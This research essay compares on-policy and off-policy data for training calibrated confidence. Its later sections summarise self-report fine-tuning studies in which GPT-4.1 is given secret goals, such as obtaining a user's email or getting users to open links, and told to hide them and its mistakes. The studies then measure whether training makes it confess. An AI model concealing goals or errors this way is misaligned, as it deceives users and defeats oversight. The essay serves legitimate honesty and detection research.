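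But a recorded outcome can also be used to score a new answer. For example, the current model can forecast last year's election, and we can score its forecast against the known result. Ye et al. and Turtel et al. trained their forecasting models this way, so the forecasts were on-policy even though the events were old. The long wait for outcomes is a reason to use old questions, and on-policy training can use those too.

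When a question is about a past election, the model's earlier training data may already include the result. The model can then give the winner a probability of 0.99 and earn a high reward without learning to forecast. Restricting its searches to older articles doesn't remove the memorized result. Switching to recorded forecasts wouldn't help, because the model could use the same result to judge them.

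The case for off-policy data is stronger when the recorded decision affected the outcome. A biopsy result can be used to score any new diagnosis, but a treatment record, like the legal office's log of routed letters, shows only what happened after the action taken. If a patient recovered on drug A, the record provides no reward for a model that recommends drug B, but the model can still learn from it to predict recovery on drug A.

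Even that prediction will be overconfident for severely ill patients if doctors gave drug A mostly to people with mild illness and didn't record severity.

### Recorded data contains errors the model rarely makes

As a model improves, it makes fewer mistakes, which leaves fewer examples for learning when its answers are likely to be wrong. Ni and colleagues give this as a reason to keep answers from early in training. Suppose an early version of a model misreads units in 5% of physics answers and the current version does so in 0.1%. Among 5,600 answers, the early version would make about 280 of these errors and the current version about six. Six examples are too few to learn from, yet the error might become common again on unfamiliar problems.

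CoCal's results on new subjects fit this argument. With success rates included in the labels, Ni and colleagues' companion had an ECE of 0.104 on factual questions, compared with 0.176 for the matching version of PostCal, which learned only from the finished model's answers. The order of the training data also differed, so the extra errors aren't the only possible explanation.

The objection is that errors made by earlier versions of the model, or by other models, may not resemble the current model's errors. Suppose a dataset contains 300 solutions with arithmetic slips, all wrong, and 700 without slips, of which 95% are right. A model can do well on this dataset by learning to spot slips, reporting a confidence near 0 when it finds one and 0.95 otherwise. If the current model never makes arithmetic slips but misreads one problem in five, it will report 0.95 for answers that are right 80%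 of the time.

Researchers have raised the same concern about lie detectors, which often fail on kinds of lie they weren't trained on. One hypothesis, discussed on Anthropic's Alignment Science blog, is that detectors trained on off-policy lies learn the wrong features.

Another model's errors can still be informative, as Xiao and colleagues' judge of Phi-3-mini's answers suggests. All the models in that study answered the same kind of exam question, so their mistakes were probably similar. Checking some of the current model's fresh answers would show whether the recorded errors are similar enough to its own.

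### Foreign errors and more general honesty

The last argument is that training a model to admit errors it wouldn't have made itself could teach it a more general honesty. The evidence comes from supervised training of yes-or-no admissions, not reinforcement learning of probabilities.

Li, Phuong and Tan (2025) introduced the method, self-report fine-tuning (SRFT), in *Spilling the Beans*. They wrote 770 short dialogues from 385 factual questions. In each, the assistant answers a question, correctly in half the dialogues and wrongly in the rest. The user then asks whether the answer was true, and the assistant replies honestly. They fine-tuned GPT-4.1 on both of the assistant's turns, so it learned to give the wrong answers as well as to admit them.

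They then gave the model a secret goal, such as obtaining a user's email address, along with instructions not to reveal it. When they asked the untrained model directly, it always denied having such a goal. The trained model admitted it so reliably, with so few false admissions, that its average F1 score was 0.98. (F1 combines the share of secret goals detected with the share of admissions that are true, and 1 is perfect.)

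The drawback is that SRFT trains the model to make mistakes. Chaurasia, Tan and Li (2026) tried to avoid this by using mistakes that GPT-4.1 already made. They sampled ten answers to each question in MMLU-Pro, a set of difficult exam questions, and kept questions that the model answered correctly 40% to 80% of the time. They then built matched training sets with the same questions and wording:

- In the foreign version, the wrong answer was an option that the model never chose in its ten attempts.
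- In the own version, it was one of the model's actual wrong answers.

They call these off-policy and on-policy. *Spilling the Beans* instead calls its supplied mistakes on-policy, because the model learns to produce them during training. Both versions are offline by the definition used for calibration, since the researchers collected all the answers before training.

The foreign version transferred much further. In one test, the researchers gave the model a right or wrong answer as though the model had written it, and told it to argue for the answer and conceal any mistake. They measured how much more often it admitted a mistake when the answer was wrong than when it was right. The difference was 48 percentage points for the foreign version and 5 for the own version, which did no better than the untrained model. Without the instruction to conceal mistakes, all three models admitted them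 reliably.

The gap was wider when the model acted as a tutor while secretly trying to obtain an email address or get the user to open a link. The foreign version detected nearly all of these secret goals when the researchers asked about them directly, and only it reliably revealed them under open-ended questioning. A third version, trained on all ten of the model's answers, right and wrong, also did much worse than the foreign one, despite having about four to five times as many examples.

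The foreign version also reduced the model's accuracy much more. On factual questions that the original GPT-4.1 had answered correctly, it was wrong 48% of the time, compared with 11% for the own version and 43% for the original SRFT model.

Chaurasia and colleagues tested two explanations for the difference in transfer, and neither held up:

- **The model believes its own mistakes.** If so, admitting them would not teach it to report what it believes. The researchers compared mistakes that the model made in 13% of its attempts, on average, with mistakes that it made in 65%. Training on either set gave nearly the same result on secret goals, well below the foreign version.
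- **The model learns only to reject its own answers.** In fact, both versions rejected foreign wrong answers 89% of the time. The own version rejected the model's own wrong answers more often than the foreign version did (47% compared with 27%), yet its honesty transferred less.

The first explanation may still be partly right. Li, Phuong and Tan trained a model on hard questions that it consistently got wrong. Transfer mostly disappeared when the admissions were true but contradicted the model's apparent belief, and much of it returned when they matched that belief. By design, the model has almost no belief in foreign answers, so a small amount of belief might be enough to weaken transfer. Chaurasia and colleagues acknowledge that their data can't separate the effect of an answer's source from the effect of the model having no belief in it.

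Alternatively, the damage and the benefit may have the same cause. When Li, Phuong and Tan trained the model only on the admissions and supplied the wrong answers as fixed context, the model revealed no details of its secret goals, and detection fell sharply on two of the four tasks. Training the model to give false answers may make it less honest about those questions, so training on the admissions would have more dishonesty to correct.

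The study is limited to one model, mostly with one random seed, and its test of belief used a small sample. GPT-4.1 is closed, so the researchers couldn't examine its internal states. They also report the untrained model's error rate inconsistently, as essentially zero in the summary and 9% in the results. Both figures could be true if the model got every question right when the researchers selected the questions and missed 9% on a second attempt. The own version's 11% error rate is a small increase from 9% but a substantial one from essentially zero.

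A developer could avoid the loss of accuracy by keeping the trained model as a separate auditor. Li, Phuong and Tan had an SRFT copy answer questions about what the original GPT-4.1 had done. The copy detected secret goals slightly less well and revealed fewer details, but did much better than the untrained model. It was less reliable when the prompt also supplied an innocent cover story.

It is unclear whether these results apply to calibration. Neither study measured whether answers given with 70% confidence are correct 70% of the time. Off-policy calibration also usually keeps the recorded answer fixed and trains only the confidence report. The most similar version of these experiments trained only the admissions, and most of the transfer disappeared.
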